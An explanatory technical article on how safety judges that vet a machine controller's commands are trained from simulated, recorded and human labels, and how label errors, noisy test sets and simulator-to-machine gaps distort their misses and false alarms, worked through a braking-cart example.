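# Training data for a safety judge: labels from simulators and recorded controller behaviour, and what happens when they are wrong

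## What a safety judge is and what its training data contain

A safety judge is a model that checks a controller's commands before a machine carries them out. The controller is the program or learned policy that sends the commands, for instance a neural network that steers a car from camera images. At each moment the controller proposes a controller output, which is one command or a short sequence of commands, and the judge accepts or rejects it based on the machine's recent state. An output is invalid if carrying it out would break the stated safety requirement or make a breach unavoidable, and valid otherwise. The judge learns this distinction from examples labelled valid or invalid. The labels come from simulators, recordings of real machines, people or other models. All of these sources mislabel some examples, and a judge trained on those examples can make the same mistakes when it checks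 commands on a real machine.

### The judge and its fallback

A rejection is useful only if something else can then take control. The fallback is a simpler controller whose one job is to keep the machine safe, for example by braking to a stop. Control engineers call this general layout run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that watches the machine's state and the main controller's output, and a backup controller that replaces or changes the command when safety requires it. In one of the paper's cases, the main controller was a person, a student pilot who passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above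 the ground.

The best-known version of the layout is the Simplex architecture, which *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, adapts to neural controllers. A decision module hands control to the fallback as soon as the main controller proposes an "unrecoverable" command, one that would, within one time step, put the machine in a state from which the fallback can no longer guarantee safety. The fallback is simpler than the main controller, so engineers can verify it even when they cannot verify the main controller. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which flies on a complex controller while a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the plane within the 747's limits.

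In traditional Simplex, the fallback keeps control permanently after a single rejection, whereas Phan and colleagues return control once the danger has passed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the requirement to prove the fallback safe in advance with checks during operation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on the basic layout of a learned controller, a runtime monitor and a verified safe controller.

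A learned judge is meant for cases where engineers lack equations for the machine that are good enough for the decision module to calculate its verdict. Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2023), in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, study one such case, a controller that works from images of thousands of pixels, with no model of how the machine moves or how its camera produces the images. They predict whether the machine will be safe some steps later, but do not cover how control is handed to a fallback. Such a predictor has no equations of motion to check a command against, so it has to learn to predict danger from its training data.

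### A cart and a wall

A cart on a straight track moves at 4 m/s towards a wall. Its brakes slow it at 5 m/s². The safety requirement is that the cart does not hit the wall. The controller proposes to hold speed for 0.5 s.

During that half second the cart travels 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 m. It is then still moving at 4 m/s, and stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes v²/(2a), here 16/10 = 1.6 m. Phan and colleagues use the same formula for a ground rover whose fallback is to brake as hard as it can. The output is therefore valid only if the wall is at least 3.6 m away when the controller proposes it.

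The 1.6 m needed for braking is easy to forget. Suppose the wall is 3.0 m away. When the half second ends, the cart has touched nothing and has 1.0 m of track left, but even with full braking it will hit the wall at about 2.4 m/s (the square root of 16 − 2 × 5 × 1.0). Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall yet but is already unsafe because it can no longer stop in time.

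By the same arithmetic, a rejection helps when the wall is between 1.6 m and 3.6 m away, because holding speed is invalid but immediate braking still saves the cart. Closer than 1.6 m, nothing saves it, and the judge would have had to reject an earlier output. These figures assume the brakes deliver 5 m/s². If the real cart's brakes are weaker, both distances are longer.

The judge also has to answer in time. Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a small network to score the commands of a robot arm. The network raised the median time per decision from 681 to 718 milliseconds. GPT-6 in the same role raised it to about 7.4 seconds, during which a cart at 4 m/s travels almost 30 m. The network closely resembles a safety judge, but it ranks two candidate outputs and the robot executes the better-scoring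 one, so it never rejects both.

### One training example, field by field

For the cart, a complete training example could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Recent sensor history | Position (now 5.0 m from the wall), speed, motor current and energy use over the last second |
| Proposed output | Hold 4 m/s for 0.5 s |
| Label | Valid |
| Label source | Simulator, with braking set to 5 m/s² |

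**Sensor history.** A single sensor reading is seldom enough to determine a machine's state. One camera image shows where a car is but not how fast it is moving, so Mao and colleagues use a window of past images. Past commands also help. A car halfway through a bend is less likely to get round it if its controller has not yet changed the steering angle. Motor current and energy use can indicate things that no sensor measures directly. If the cart draws more current than usual for the same acceleration, it is probably carrying a heavier load, and a heavier cart needs more room to stop with the same braking force. If energy use on the same stretch of track gradually rises, the cause may be a dragging brake or a worn bearing.

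The **proposed output** field has to hold what the controller proposed, even when the machine did something else. After a rejection the fallback acts, so what happens next is the fallback's result. Pairing the rejected output with the safe stop that followed would mark a dangerous command as harmless. Phan and colleagues deal with this by running the neural controller in "shadow mode" while the fallback drives, simulating one time step of what the controller's command would have done and storing that result. They use these samples to retrain the controller, but a judge's data need the same care. Hsieh and colleagues have a milder form of the problem. Their examples contain camera images, the arm's own position readings, recent history, the executed commands and the final success or failure of the run (one recorded execution from start to finish). The robot normally executes eight commands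 before it plans again. They leave out examples in which it executed fewer, so that no label attaches to commands that never ran.

**Label.** Datasets can define "safe" differently. Mao and colleagues record whether the machine is in a safe state exactly k steps after the last observation, with k between 20 and 200 for their racing car. A car that leaves the track and returns before step k therefore counts as safe, as does one that is on the track at step k but sliding towards the edge. Neither case fits the definition of a valid output given above, so anyone training a judge on such data has to decide whether the difference matters for their machine.

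Storing each label's source takes almost no space. If someone later finds that the simulator assumed the wrong braking figure, they can use this record to find exactly the affected examples and relabel them.

The mix of safe and unsafe examples also matters. Mao and colleagues chose simulated environments over recorded driving data partly because safety violations are rare in the real world and a judge needs many of them to learn from. They then resampled their training and test data to have equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, so the test sets contain a far higher proportion of violations than a well-behaved machine would normally meet.

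### Data from one controller and data that record the action

Mao and colleagues define two kinds of dataset. In both, y is an observation, u is a command, x is the true state of the machine, and φ(x) is 1 if that state is safe and 0 if it is not.

- An *observation-controller dataset* pairs a series of observations (yᵢ₋ₘ, …, yᵢ) with the safety label φ(xᵢ₊ₖ) from k steps later. All of it comes from running one fixed controller.
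- An *observation-action dataset* pairs each observation with the command that went with it, ((yᵢ₋ₘ₊₁, uᵢ₋ₘ₊₁), …, (yᵢ, uᵢ)), and attaches the same kind of label. It can mix data from several controllers.

An observation-controller dataset can leave out the commands because the controller is fixed, so the observation already determines the command. But the judge then learns to predict outcomes under that particular controller. Suppose a cautious controller always brakes when the wall is 4 m away. In its data, a cart 4 m from the wall, moving at 4 m/s, ends up safe. If it is replaced with a controller that holds speed until the wall is 1 m away, the same sensor history precedes a crash, but the judge still predicts safety. A judge that also takes the command as input might detect the change.

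Mao and colleagues expected this flexibility to make the judge less accurate. They tested predictors on two simulated tasks, driving a racing car and balancing a pole on a moving base, with 240,000 and 90,000 training samples respectively. For predictors that go straight from images to a safety label, they found no significant difference in F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) between the two kinds of data. The predictors that saw the actions wrongly labelled a slightly smaller share of unsafe situations as safe. This evidence is encouraging but narrow, because every controller in the study was a deep Q-network and both tasks were simple. In the follow-up, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) trained all their models on observation-action data and added a physical case, a small camera-driven racing car.

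Even when an example records the action, its label still depends on the controller, because the label arrives k steps later and the example does not contain the commands the controller issues in between. Hsieh and colleagues include this dependence in their definition, estimating the probability of success if the robot executes the candidate commands and the original policy acts from then on. If a dataset pools a careful controller with a careless one, it can contain two examples with the same history, the same output and opposite labels, both accurate.

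### Where the labels come from

A labelling rule is the procedure that assigns valid or invalid to an example. The rules draw on four sources:

- *Simulated outcome:* a program computes what the machine would do after the output and checks the result against the safety requirement.
- *Recorded outcome:* the machine carries out the output, and the label follows from what happened, as with the successes and failures of Hsieh and colleagues' robot arm.
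- *Human judgement:* a person looks at the situation, or creates it on purpose, and decides whether it is safe.
- *Another model's judgement:* a second model assigns the label, for instance a vision-language model that watches a video of a robot and marks the attempt as a success or a failure.

In *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016) train a safety judge on a human instructor's driving and pair it with a fallback policy. The instructor drove a car in the racing game *Assetto Corsa*, deliberately alternating between safe driving and driving on or beyond the edge of the road. States with the car on the road and facing the right way were labelled +1, and all others −1. A network learned these labels, and whenever its score fell below a threshold, an earlier driving policy took over from the one still in training. With this fallback, accidents fell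 from 67 to 47 per 15,000 frames early in training and from 44.5 to 23.3 in the last and longest stretch, so the labels were evidently good enough to be useful. But the network receives only the car's state, not the proposed command, so it cannot distinguish a harmless command from a dangerous one in the same position.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 systems that score robot behaviour and groups them in a similar way, by who or what supplies the judgement. It concludes that the judgements that are cheapest and easiest to collect in quantity are the least informative about whether the robot did its task. This is an interpretation of a varied literature, not a measurement, but it explains why people keep mixing label sources, because paying a person to check every half second of a robot's operation would be too expensive.

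### Misses, false alarms and wrong labels

Errors can occur in the training data or in the judge's decisions, and each has two directions.

| Error | Meaning | On the cart |
|---|---|---|
| False-valid label | An invalid output carries the label valid | The wall is 3.0 m away, and the labelling rule checked only that the cart had not hit it after 0.5 s |
| False-invalid label | A valid output carries the label invalid | The wall is 5.0 m away, and an annotator thought the cart looked too close |
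| Miss | The judge accepts an invalid output | The wall is 3.0 m away, and the cart hits it at about 2.4 m/s |
| False alarm | The judge rejects a valid output | The wall is 5.0 m away, and the fallback stops the cart 3.4 m short of it |

Training on invalid outputs labelled valid tends to make a judge miss invalid outputs, and training on valid outputs labelled invalid tends to make it raise false alarms. But a judge can still decide correctly despite a few scattered wrong labels, and it can miss an invalid output even when all its training labels were correct.

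A miss is usually worse than a false alarm, because it uses up the room the fallback needed. When the judge evaluates the next output, the cart is 1.0 m from the wall and needs 1.6 m to stop, so a correct rejection comes too late. After a false alarm, the cart is stopped and undamaged, and somebody can restart it. Wan and colleagues name hardware damage as the consequence of error when a judge decides at run time whether a command may go ahead.

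Stopping is not always harmless. A car that brakes for no reason on a motorway may get hit from behind. Under the traditional Simplex rule, in which the fallback never returns control, one false alarm can end the mission. If a judge needlessly stops a machine twenty times a day, the operators will be tempted to switch the judge off.

Published error rates need careful reading because "false positive" can mean either a miss or a false alarm. Mao and colleagues use it for a miss, where the model predicts that an unsafe situation is safe. In much of the failure-detection work that Wan and colleagues survey, it means an alarm raised on a successful run. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting the two types of error separately, with the number of labels behind each. A single accuracy figure can hide misses. For example, if 10 of 1,000 outputs are invalid, a judge that accepts everything is 99%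 accurate but misses all ten.

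## Theory: how wrong labels change a judge

A judge usually estimates how likely the proposed output is to be invalid, and rejects the output if the estimate is above a chosen threshold. Wrong training labels change the estimate. When the errors are random, a one-line formula gives the size of the change, and anyone who knows the error rates can undo the change. When the errors cluster in certain situations, the judge can learn them as thoroughly as the correct labels, and more data will not help.

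### The probability a judge learns

Let η be the true probability that an output is invalid, given everything the judge receives as input. η is often strictly between 0 and 1 because the inputs omit relevant information. Suppose a cart is 3.8 m from the wall and its controller outputs a command to hold speed. A light cart could still stop in time after that, but a heavily loaded one could not. If the sensors do not reveal the load and 30% of carts with this sensor history are too heavy to stop, then η is 0.3.

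Let a be the false-invalid rate, the probability that a valid output gets the label invalid. Let b be the false-valid rate, the probability that an invalid output gets the label valid. For now, assume both rates are the same for every example. An output can get the label invalid in two ways. Either it is invalid and the label is right, with probability η(1−b), or it is valid and the label is wrong, with probability (1−η)a. Adding the two gives

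P(label is invalid) = η(1−b) + (1−η)a = (1−a−b)η + a.

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derives this expression for class-conditional noise, where the chance of an error depends only on the true label. A judge that fits the noisy labels well learns this probability instead of η. As η rises from 0 to 1, the learned probability rises only from a to 1−b. The formula needs a + b to be less than 1. If a + b = 1, the learned probability equals a for every η, so the labels carry no information.

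The judge rejects an output when the learned probability is above its cut t. Solving (1−a−b)η + a > t for η gives the threshold that the judge really applies:

η > (t−a)/(1−a−b).

| a | b | Cut t | Range of the learned probability | Real threshold on η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.17 |

With a = 0 and b = 0.4, the labelling rule labels every valid output correctly but mislabels 40% of the invalid ones as valid. If 100 situations look identical to the judge and the output is invalid in 80 of them, only 48 get the label "invalid". The judge therefore learns a 0.48 probability of invalidity and, with a threshold of 0.5, accepts all 100 outputs. At that threshold, it accepts outputs that have up to an 83% chance of being invalid.

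With a = b = 0.2 and the same cut, no decision changes, because equal error rates move each estimate towards 0.5 but never across it. In one example, Natarajan and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in each class of a two-dimensional test problem and trained a support vector machine (a standard classifier) on the result. Its accuracy on correct labels was 88.5%, against 90.8% without any flipping.

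If a and b stay at 0.2 but the cut drops to 0.1, the judge rejects everything. Even a cart 50 m from the wall, with η = 0, gets a learned probability of 0.2, which is above the cut.

A threshold of 0.1 is a reasonable choice for a safety judge. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) restates the standard rule for setting a threshold from how bad each kind of error is. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm and correct decisions carry no penalty, the best threshold on η is 1/(1+9) = 0.1. The harmless case in the table applies when misses and false alarms are equally bad, which is seldom true for a machine that can cause damage.

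The harm from a shifted threshold depends on how many outputs have η between the intended threshold and the actual one. If the sensors capture nearly everything that matters, η is almost always close to 0 or 1, and moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.83 changes few decisions. But if the threshold falls below zero, η is always above it, so the judge gives every output the same label however good the sensors are.

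### Correcting for known error rates

If a and b are known, the simplest fix is to move the judge's threshold. To apply a threshold of t to the true probability, the judge should reject at a learned probability of a + (1−a−b)t. A true threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.3 when a = 0 and b = 0.4, and a true threshold of 0.1 becomes 0.26 when a = b = 0.2.

Natarajan and colleagues instead build the correction into training. Training assigns a penalty, or loss, to the judge's answer on each example. Write ℓ(invalid) for the penalty the answer would receive if the correct label were invalid, and ℓ(valid) for the penalty if it were valid. Their corrected penalties are

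- for an example labelled invalid, [(1−a)ℓ(invalid) − bℓ(valid)] / (1−a−b);
- for an example labelled valid, [(1−b)ℓ(valid) − aℓ(invalid)] / (1−a−b).

Averaged over the random label errors, the corrected penalties equal those that correct labels would have produced. For example, let a = 0 and b = 0.4, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Suppose an output is truly invalid, so its label is right 60% of the time. If the judge accepts it, the corrected penalty is 1/0.6 = 1.67 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong, which averages to 1. If the judge rejects it, the corrected penalty is −0.67 when the label is right and 1 when it is wrong, which averages to 0.

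The corrected penalties vary more than the original ones, so the judge needs more examples before they average out. Natarajan and colleagues prove a guarantee in which the effect of noise is given by the factor (1+|a−b|)/(1−a−b), which is 1.67 for a = b = 0.2 and 10 for a = b = 0.45. For the linear models they analyse, the term with this factor shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a factor of 10 means the judge needs 100 times as much data to keep the term as small as it would be with correct labels, where the factor is 1.

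Their other method keeps the original penalties and weights them by label. In the 2018 paper, the weights are 1−α for examples labelled invalid and α for examples labelled valid, where α is the same a + (1−a−b)t as above. With only false-valid errors at 40% and a true threshold of 0.5, an example labelled invalid gets a weight of 0.7 and one labelled valid gets 0.3. It makes sense to give invalid labels more weight here, since all of them are correct and some of the valid labels are wrong.

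The 2018 experiments gave mixed results. The team flipped labels in seven standard datasets and compared ordinary logistic regression with the corrected loss. On a spam-filtering dataset with 30% of the positive and 10% of the negative labels flipped, accuracy was 72.4% without the correction and 89.3% with it. But when they flipped 40% of the labels in both classes and scored each method by the average of its accuracy on the two classes, the corrected loss did worse than ordinary logistic regression on all seven datasets. On the Heart dataset it reached 51.6%, barely above guessing, while ordinary logistic regression reached 74.1%. When the error rates are equal, the correction has little to fix, and when a + b is 0.8, it needs much more data. The programs also had to choose the error rates by testing candidate values on noisy held-out examples, because they were not given the true rates.

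### When the assumed rates are wrong

Suppose an engineer corrects with assumed rates a′ and b′ while the true ones are a and b. Substituting the corrected cut into the threshold formula gives a real threshold of

[a′ − a + (1−a′−b′)t] / (1−a−b).

At low thresholds the false-invalid rate matters most. Suppose b = b′ = 0 and the intended threshold is 0.1. If 10% of valid outputs are labelled invalid but the engineer assumes 20%, the real threshold is (0.1 + 0.08)/0.9 = 0.2, so the judge accepts outputs with up to twice the intended risk. If the engineer assumes there are no such errors, the real threshold falls to 0, and the judge rejects any output with a nonzero chance of being invalid. A mistake about b has a smaller effect. With a = a′ = 0, true b = 0.4 and assumed b′ = 0.2, the real threshold is 0.13.

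Natarajan and colleagues tested their methods with assumed label-error rates that were off by 0.1 to 0.4. Accuracy fell as the mistake grew but usually stayed close to what the correct rates gave, and they call the methods fairly robust. The tests measured only accuracy, and the true error rates were always equal in the two directions, so the results don't cover a safety judge with a threshold of 0.1.

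The error rates have to be estimated. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) notes that learning algorithms often require an upper bound on the amount of corruption, and describes how to estimate one from a separate set of noisy examples when the errors are purely random. A more direct way is to check the labels of a small set of examples by a stronger method, creating a trusted set. Comparing the checked labels with the original ones gives both rates, but b is hard to estimate because it depends on truly invalid outputs, which are usually rare.

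### Errors that follow a pattern

So far every valid output has had the same chance of a wrong label, and so has every invalid one. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, let both rates vary with the input x. The formula still holds at each input, with that input's own rates:

learned probability at x = (1 − a(x) − b(x))η(x) + a(x).

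The threshold shift is now different in different situations, so average rates no longer describe it.

One of their results is that if a(x) and b(x) are equal at every input and below 0.5, a cut at 0.5 is still correct everywhere, even if the error rate varies between inputs. This fails for any other cut. To apply a true threshold of 0.1, the judge would need a cut of 0.1 where the labels are perfect, 0.26 where 20% are wrong and 0.42 where 40% are wrong. A judge with one cut for all situations therefore gets at least some of them wrong, and an engineer could fix this only by knowing how the error rate varies.

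Menon and colleagues also study errors that become more frequent near the boundary between the two classes. They consider this a reasonable model of human annotation because people make more mistakes on hard cases. Under their conditions, a judge trained on such labels still ranks outputs correctly by how likely they are to be invalid, but the threshold for rejecting an output has to be set using other information.

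All of this assumes that a(x) + b(x) is below 1 at every input, so that each label carries some information. A simple labelling rule can violate this. For the cart, holding speed for half a second is invalid if the wall is closer than 3.6 m, but a rule that only checks for a collision during that half second marks it invalid below 2.0 m and valid beyond that. Every label between 2.0 m and 3.6 m is then wrong, so b(x) is 1 there, while a is 0. If the distances in the data are evenly spread, b averages 0.44 over the invalid range, because 1.6 m of the 3.6 m gets the wrong label.

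With random errors at that rate, lowering the cut from 0.5 to 0.28 would restore the intended threshold. It does nothing here, because every label in the dataset at 3.0 m is "valid". The judge therefore learns a probability of 0 that the output is invalid, and no cut above 0 will reject it. At 1.5 m every label is correct and needed no adjustment. More simulator runs would only make the judge more confident that holding speed at 3.0 m is valid.

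Errors can also cluster in one kind of situation. Suppose annotators label camera images perfectly by day but label half of the invalid outputs at night as valid, and 5% of the invalid outputs occur at night. Across the dataset b is only 2.5%, but at night the learned probability that an output is invalid never exceeds 0.5, so a judge that rejects only above 0.5 accepts every output at night. Whole-run labels also produce systematic errors, because they mark harmless early commands in a failed run as invalid.

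Recent theory has extended the guarantees to errors that depend on the input, but a safety judge may not meet its assumptions. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) treats class-dependent and input-dependent errors in one framework and obtains different learning rates for the two. It requires the label to be informative at every input; agreement on average is not enough. The cart's labels between 2.0 and 3.6 m fail this requirement.

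*Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) gives conditions under which certain bounded losses tolerate label errors that depend on the input. One condition is that the best model has zero loss on correctly labelled data. If a judge cannot observe the cart's load, identical inputs can have different correct labels, and then no model achieves zero loss. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) allows the error rate to vary with the input but requires it to be the same for every class, so it does not cover a labelling rule that makes only false-valid errors.

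Most of these results also treat the examples as independent draws, but successive moments in a robot's run resemble each other. *The Exploration of Error Bounds in Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) bounds the error of neural networks trained on dependent sequences. However, it models label noise as depending only on the true label, so its bounds don't cover errors tied to particular situations.

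A large enough neural network can also memorise individual labels instead of estimating a probability. It tends to learn the correctly labelled examples first and fit the wrong ones later, so the two groups have different loss curves during training. *CTRL* (Yue and Jha, 2022) clusters these curves to find suspect examples, removes them and retrains the network. With about 20% of labels wrong, this raised accuracy averaged over the classes by more than 10%. The method was tested on real-world errors and on simulated ones whose rates depended on the class. It would probably miss the cart's errors, because "valid beyond 2.0 m" is at least as simple a rule as "valid beyond 3.6 m", so nothing makes the wrong labels slower to learn.

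### When the test labels are wrong too

Engineers measure a judge by comparing its verdicts with labels on examples it was not trained on. Errors in those labels make the score wrong, and the effect is much larger when invalid outputs are rare.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 examples, of which 100 are truly invalid and 9,900 are valid. The labelling rule marks all the invalid examples correctly but also marks 99 of the valid ones, or 1%, as invalid. A perfect judge rejects the 100 and accepts the 9,900. But 199 examples are labelled invalid, and the judge accepts 99 of them, so its apparent miss rate is 99/199, or almost 50%, when its real miss rate is zero. The labels have an error rate of only about 1%, whereas Yue and Jha cite a rate of close to 6% for the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

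False-valid labels can hide real misses. This is most likely when the same labelling rule supplies both the training and test labels. If the cart's judge learns the faulty two-metre rule exactly, it scores 100% against the test labels but misses 44% of the invalid outputs.

Random errors are less misleading if the aim is only to compare judges. Suppose a fraction r of the test labels is wrong, at the same rate in both directions, and a judge is wrong on a fraction e of the examples. The judge disagrees with the label when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on a fraction r + (1−2r)e of the examples. With r = 0.2, a perfect judge appears to be wrong 20% of the time and a judge with 10% errors appears to be wrong 26% of the time, so the better judge still has the lower measured error rate. Diochnos uses this preserved ordering to explain why choosing the model that best fits randomly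 corrupted labels works, given enough data. The ordering applies only to total error rates, though, and a judge with fewer errors overall can still have more misses.

Rechecking the outputs on which the judge and the label disagree can find many of the mistakes with little work. In the first example, this means rechecking 99 outputs instead of 10,000. It misses outputs that both get wrong in the same way, so someone also has to recheck a sample of the outputs on which they agree.

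### How many invalid examples a test needs

Even with perfect labels, a small test cannot support a strong claim about misses. Suppose a judge really misses 0.1% of invalid outputs. The chance that it gets through n independent invalid examples without a miss is 0.999ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%, this chance must be no more than 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

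So the test needs about 3,000 correctly labelled invalid outputs, and the judge must reject all of them. If the judge misses one, the test needs about 4,700. A test with 100 invalid outputs and no misses can only show that the miss rate is below about 3%.

If 1% of a controller's outputs are invalid, collecting 3,000 invalid ones takes about 300,000 outputs. The invalid outputs also have to be independent, and twenty consecutive half-second commands from one slide towards a wall are closer to one example than to twenty. The labels have to be very accurate too. If one in a thousand of the examples labelled invalid is actually valid, a perfect judge will on average appear to miss three of the 3,000 and will usually fail the test.

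*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024), which covers safety arguments for AI-based systems and uses a driverless regional train as its case study, lists inaccurate labels as a safety concern. It also notes that a cautious approach to a complex environment needs an impractically high number of test samples for a statistically significant estimate. A simulator can produce 3,000 invalid outputs in an afternoon, but the resulting miss rate applies only to simulated outputs.

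### From the simulator to the machine

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound on how badly a classifier can do in one setting after training in another. They call the settings the source and the target. For a safety judge h trained in simulation, the source S is the simulator and the target T is the physical machine. With probability at least 1−δ over the choice of unlabelled samples,

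ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d̂(S,T) + 4√[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ))/m′] + λ.

- ε_T(h) is the judge's error rate on the machine, counting misses and false alarms together. This is the quantity of interest.
- ε_S(h) is its error rate in the simulator, which is easy to measure if the simulator's labels are available.
- d̂(S,T) measures how different the inputs from the two settings look. It asks whether two judges of the type in use could disagree with each other much more often in one setting than in the other. Estimating it takes no labels, and in practice engineers can approximate it by training a classifier to tell simulated examples from recorded ones.
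- The square-root term allows for having only m′ unlabelled examples from each setting. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of judge is.
- λ is the lowest combined error, ε_S plus ε_T, that any single judge of this type can achieve on both settings.

The square-root term alone can make the bound too large to be a useful numerical limit on error. With natural logarithms, 100,000 examples from each setting and δ = 0.05, the term is 0.20 for a very simple type of judge with d = 10. With d = 1,000 the term is almost 2, so the bound excludes no possible error rate, since none can exceed 1.

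More unlabelled data does not remove the difficulty with λ. Suppose the cart brakes at 5 m/s² in the simulator but only 4 m/s² in reality. The real cart then needs 2.0 m to stop after travelling 2.0 m at full speed, so holding speed is invalid below 4.0 m instead of 3.6 m. Between 3.6 m and 4.0 m, the correct label is "valid" in the simulator and "invalid" on the real cart. A judge that sees only distance and speed must be wrong in one setting or the other. If 10% of the examples in both settings fall in this band, λ is 0.10.

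A judge that learned the simulator perfectly has ε_S = 0. The inputs look identical in the two settings, so the divergence is also zero. Everything an engineer can measure without labels from the machine looks perfect, but the judge is wrong on 10% of real outputs, and all of these errors are misses. The bound still holds because λ accounts for the whole 10%, but calculating λ requires the correct labels on the machine.

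Ben-David and colleagues write that when λ is large, no classifier does well in both settings, so training on the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good one for the target. A simpler version of the bound has a separate term for how often the two settings' correct labels differ, which they set aside because they expect it to be small in practice. That is reasonable for the text-classification problems they had in mind, since favourable reviews of books and kitchen appliances use much of the same language. But when a simulator's model of braking may be inaccurate, the difference in labels is the main problem and cannot be assumed to be small.

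A judge can miss a large share of invalid outputs even when λ is small. If the band between 3.6 and 4.0 m contains 0.1% of all outputs, λ is 0.001. If 1% of all outputs are invalid on the machine, the judge then misses a tenth of the invalid ones.

Better sensors help only partly. If the last second of sensor data includes some braking, it shows how strong the brakes are, so a single judge could in principle be right in both settings, and λ falls. But the real sensor histories then differ from the simulated ones, so the divergence term rises, and a judge trained only in simulation has seen no examples of weak brakes.

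Labelled examples from the machine improve the guarantee. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that gives a weight α to the error on target examples, which come from the machine, and 1−α to the error on source examples. The gap between this weighted error and the judge's true error on the machine is at most (1−α)(½d(S,T) + λ), where d(S,T) is the exact divergence. If the divergence is zero and λ is 0.10, raising the weight on the machine's examples from 0 to 0.8 cuts the maximum gap from 0.10 to 0.02. But a high weight makes the judge depend heavily on those examples, even if there are only a handful, so the best weight depends on how many there are and how much the two settings differ.

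## Simulation experiments in which the correct label can be computed

In a small simulated system, an engineer can compute whether any available command can still keep the machine safe. This gives the correct label for every example, so the engineer can score a labelling rule by counting how many safe examples it labels unsafe and how many unsafe examples it labels safe. Such experiments show that a rule that ignores braking distance makes few errors at low speed and many more at high speed. They also show that invalid examples invented from safe recordings can leave a machine less safe than it would be with no filter.

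### Why a short window fails

A rule that checks only for a collision during the 0.5 s output leaves out the cart's braking distance. That distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance covered in half a second grows only in proportion to the speed, so the rule gets worse as the cart gets faster:

| Speed | Labelled invalid below | Really invalid below | Share of the invalid range labelled valid |
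|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.6 m | 17% |
| 2 m/s | 1.0 m | 1.4 m | 29% |
| 4 m/s | 2.0 m | 3.6 m | 44% |
| 8 m/s | 4.0 m | 10.4 m | 62% |

A longer window does not solve this. If the simulator runs for a full second with the cart holding its speed, then at 4 m/s the rule labels the output invalid whenever the cart is within 4.0 m of the wall. Some of these labels are false-invalid, because a cart 3.8 m from the wall can hold its speed for half a second and still stop. At 8 m/s, the rule labels the output invalid only within 8.0 m, which is not far enough, so it gives false-valid labels beyond that distance.

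A look-ahead label depends on what the machine could still do after the output. For the cart, the simulator holds speed for 0.5 s and then brakes fully, and the output is valid if the cart stops before the wall. At 4 m/s the test covers 1.3 s. The simulator only needs to test full braking, because nothing else stops the cart sooner.

### Look-ahead labels for a racing car

A car can steer as well as brake, so the test has to cover more than one emergency manoeuvre. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) computed look-ahead labels for a simulated racing car based on the F1TENTH, a small research vehicle. Their model has six state variables and includes limited sideways tyre grip, a limited steering rate and a delayed motor response.

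To label a state x, they simulate 22 backup manoeuvres from it for 1.5 s each. Eighteen of these combine three levels of braking with six ways of steering, and the other four are full-throttle swerves. For each manoeuvre μ they record the smallest clearance c_μ(x) between the car and the obstacle, which is negative if the car hits it. The label is

y = tanh( max_μ c_μ(x) / κ ),

where κ sets the scale. The maximum picks out the best manoeuvre, so y is positive if at least one of the 22 keeps the car clear. The tanh function squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, which turns the label into a score instead of a plain yes or no.

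This test labels states, but a safety judge needs labels for outputs. To label a proposed output, an engineer would simulate it, check that the car hits nothing on the way, and then apply the test to the final state.

Vamsi and colleagues sampled 12,000 states around an obstacle, with varying speeds, headings and amounts of sideways slip. A geometric rule, which only checks whether the car is touching the obstacle, marked 8.57% of them unsafe, while the look-ahead rule marked 10.95%. In 2.60% of the states that the geometric rule marked safe, the car could no longer avoid hitting the obstacle.

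That percentage is small because most of the sampled states were far from danger. Of the states that were unsafe, the geometric rule labels about 22% safe (2.38 of 10.95 percentage points). As with the cart, the errors are concentrated at high speed. Below 1 m/s, 0.34% of the geometrically safe states were beyond rescue, compared with 4.37% above 4 m/s. At 5 m/s, the unsafe region extended about 1.5 m in front of the obstacle.

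Look-ahead labels can also be wrong. A state gets a false-invalid label if the list of manoeuvres leaves out the one that would have saved the car. With a single manoeuvre, 6.53% of the geometrically safe states seemed impossible to save. With eighteen, the figure was 2.61%, and adding more hardly changed it. So more than half of the states that failed the one-manoeuvre test could have been saved. The levelling-off suggests that the list is long enough, but a different type of manoeuvre, such as braking first and swerving later, might still save a few more.

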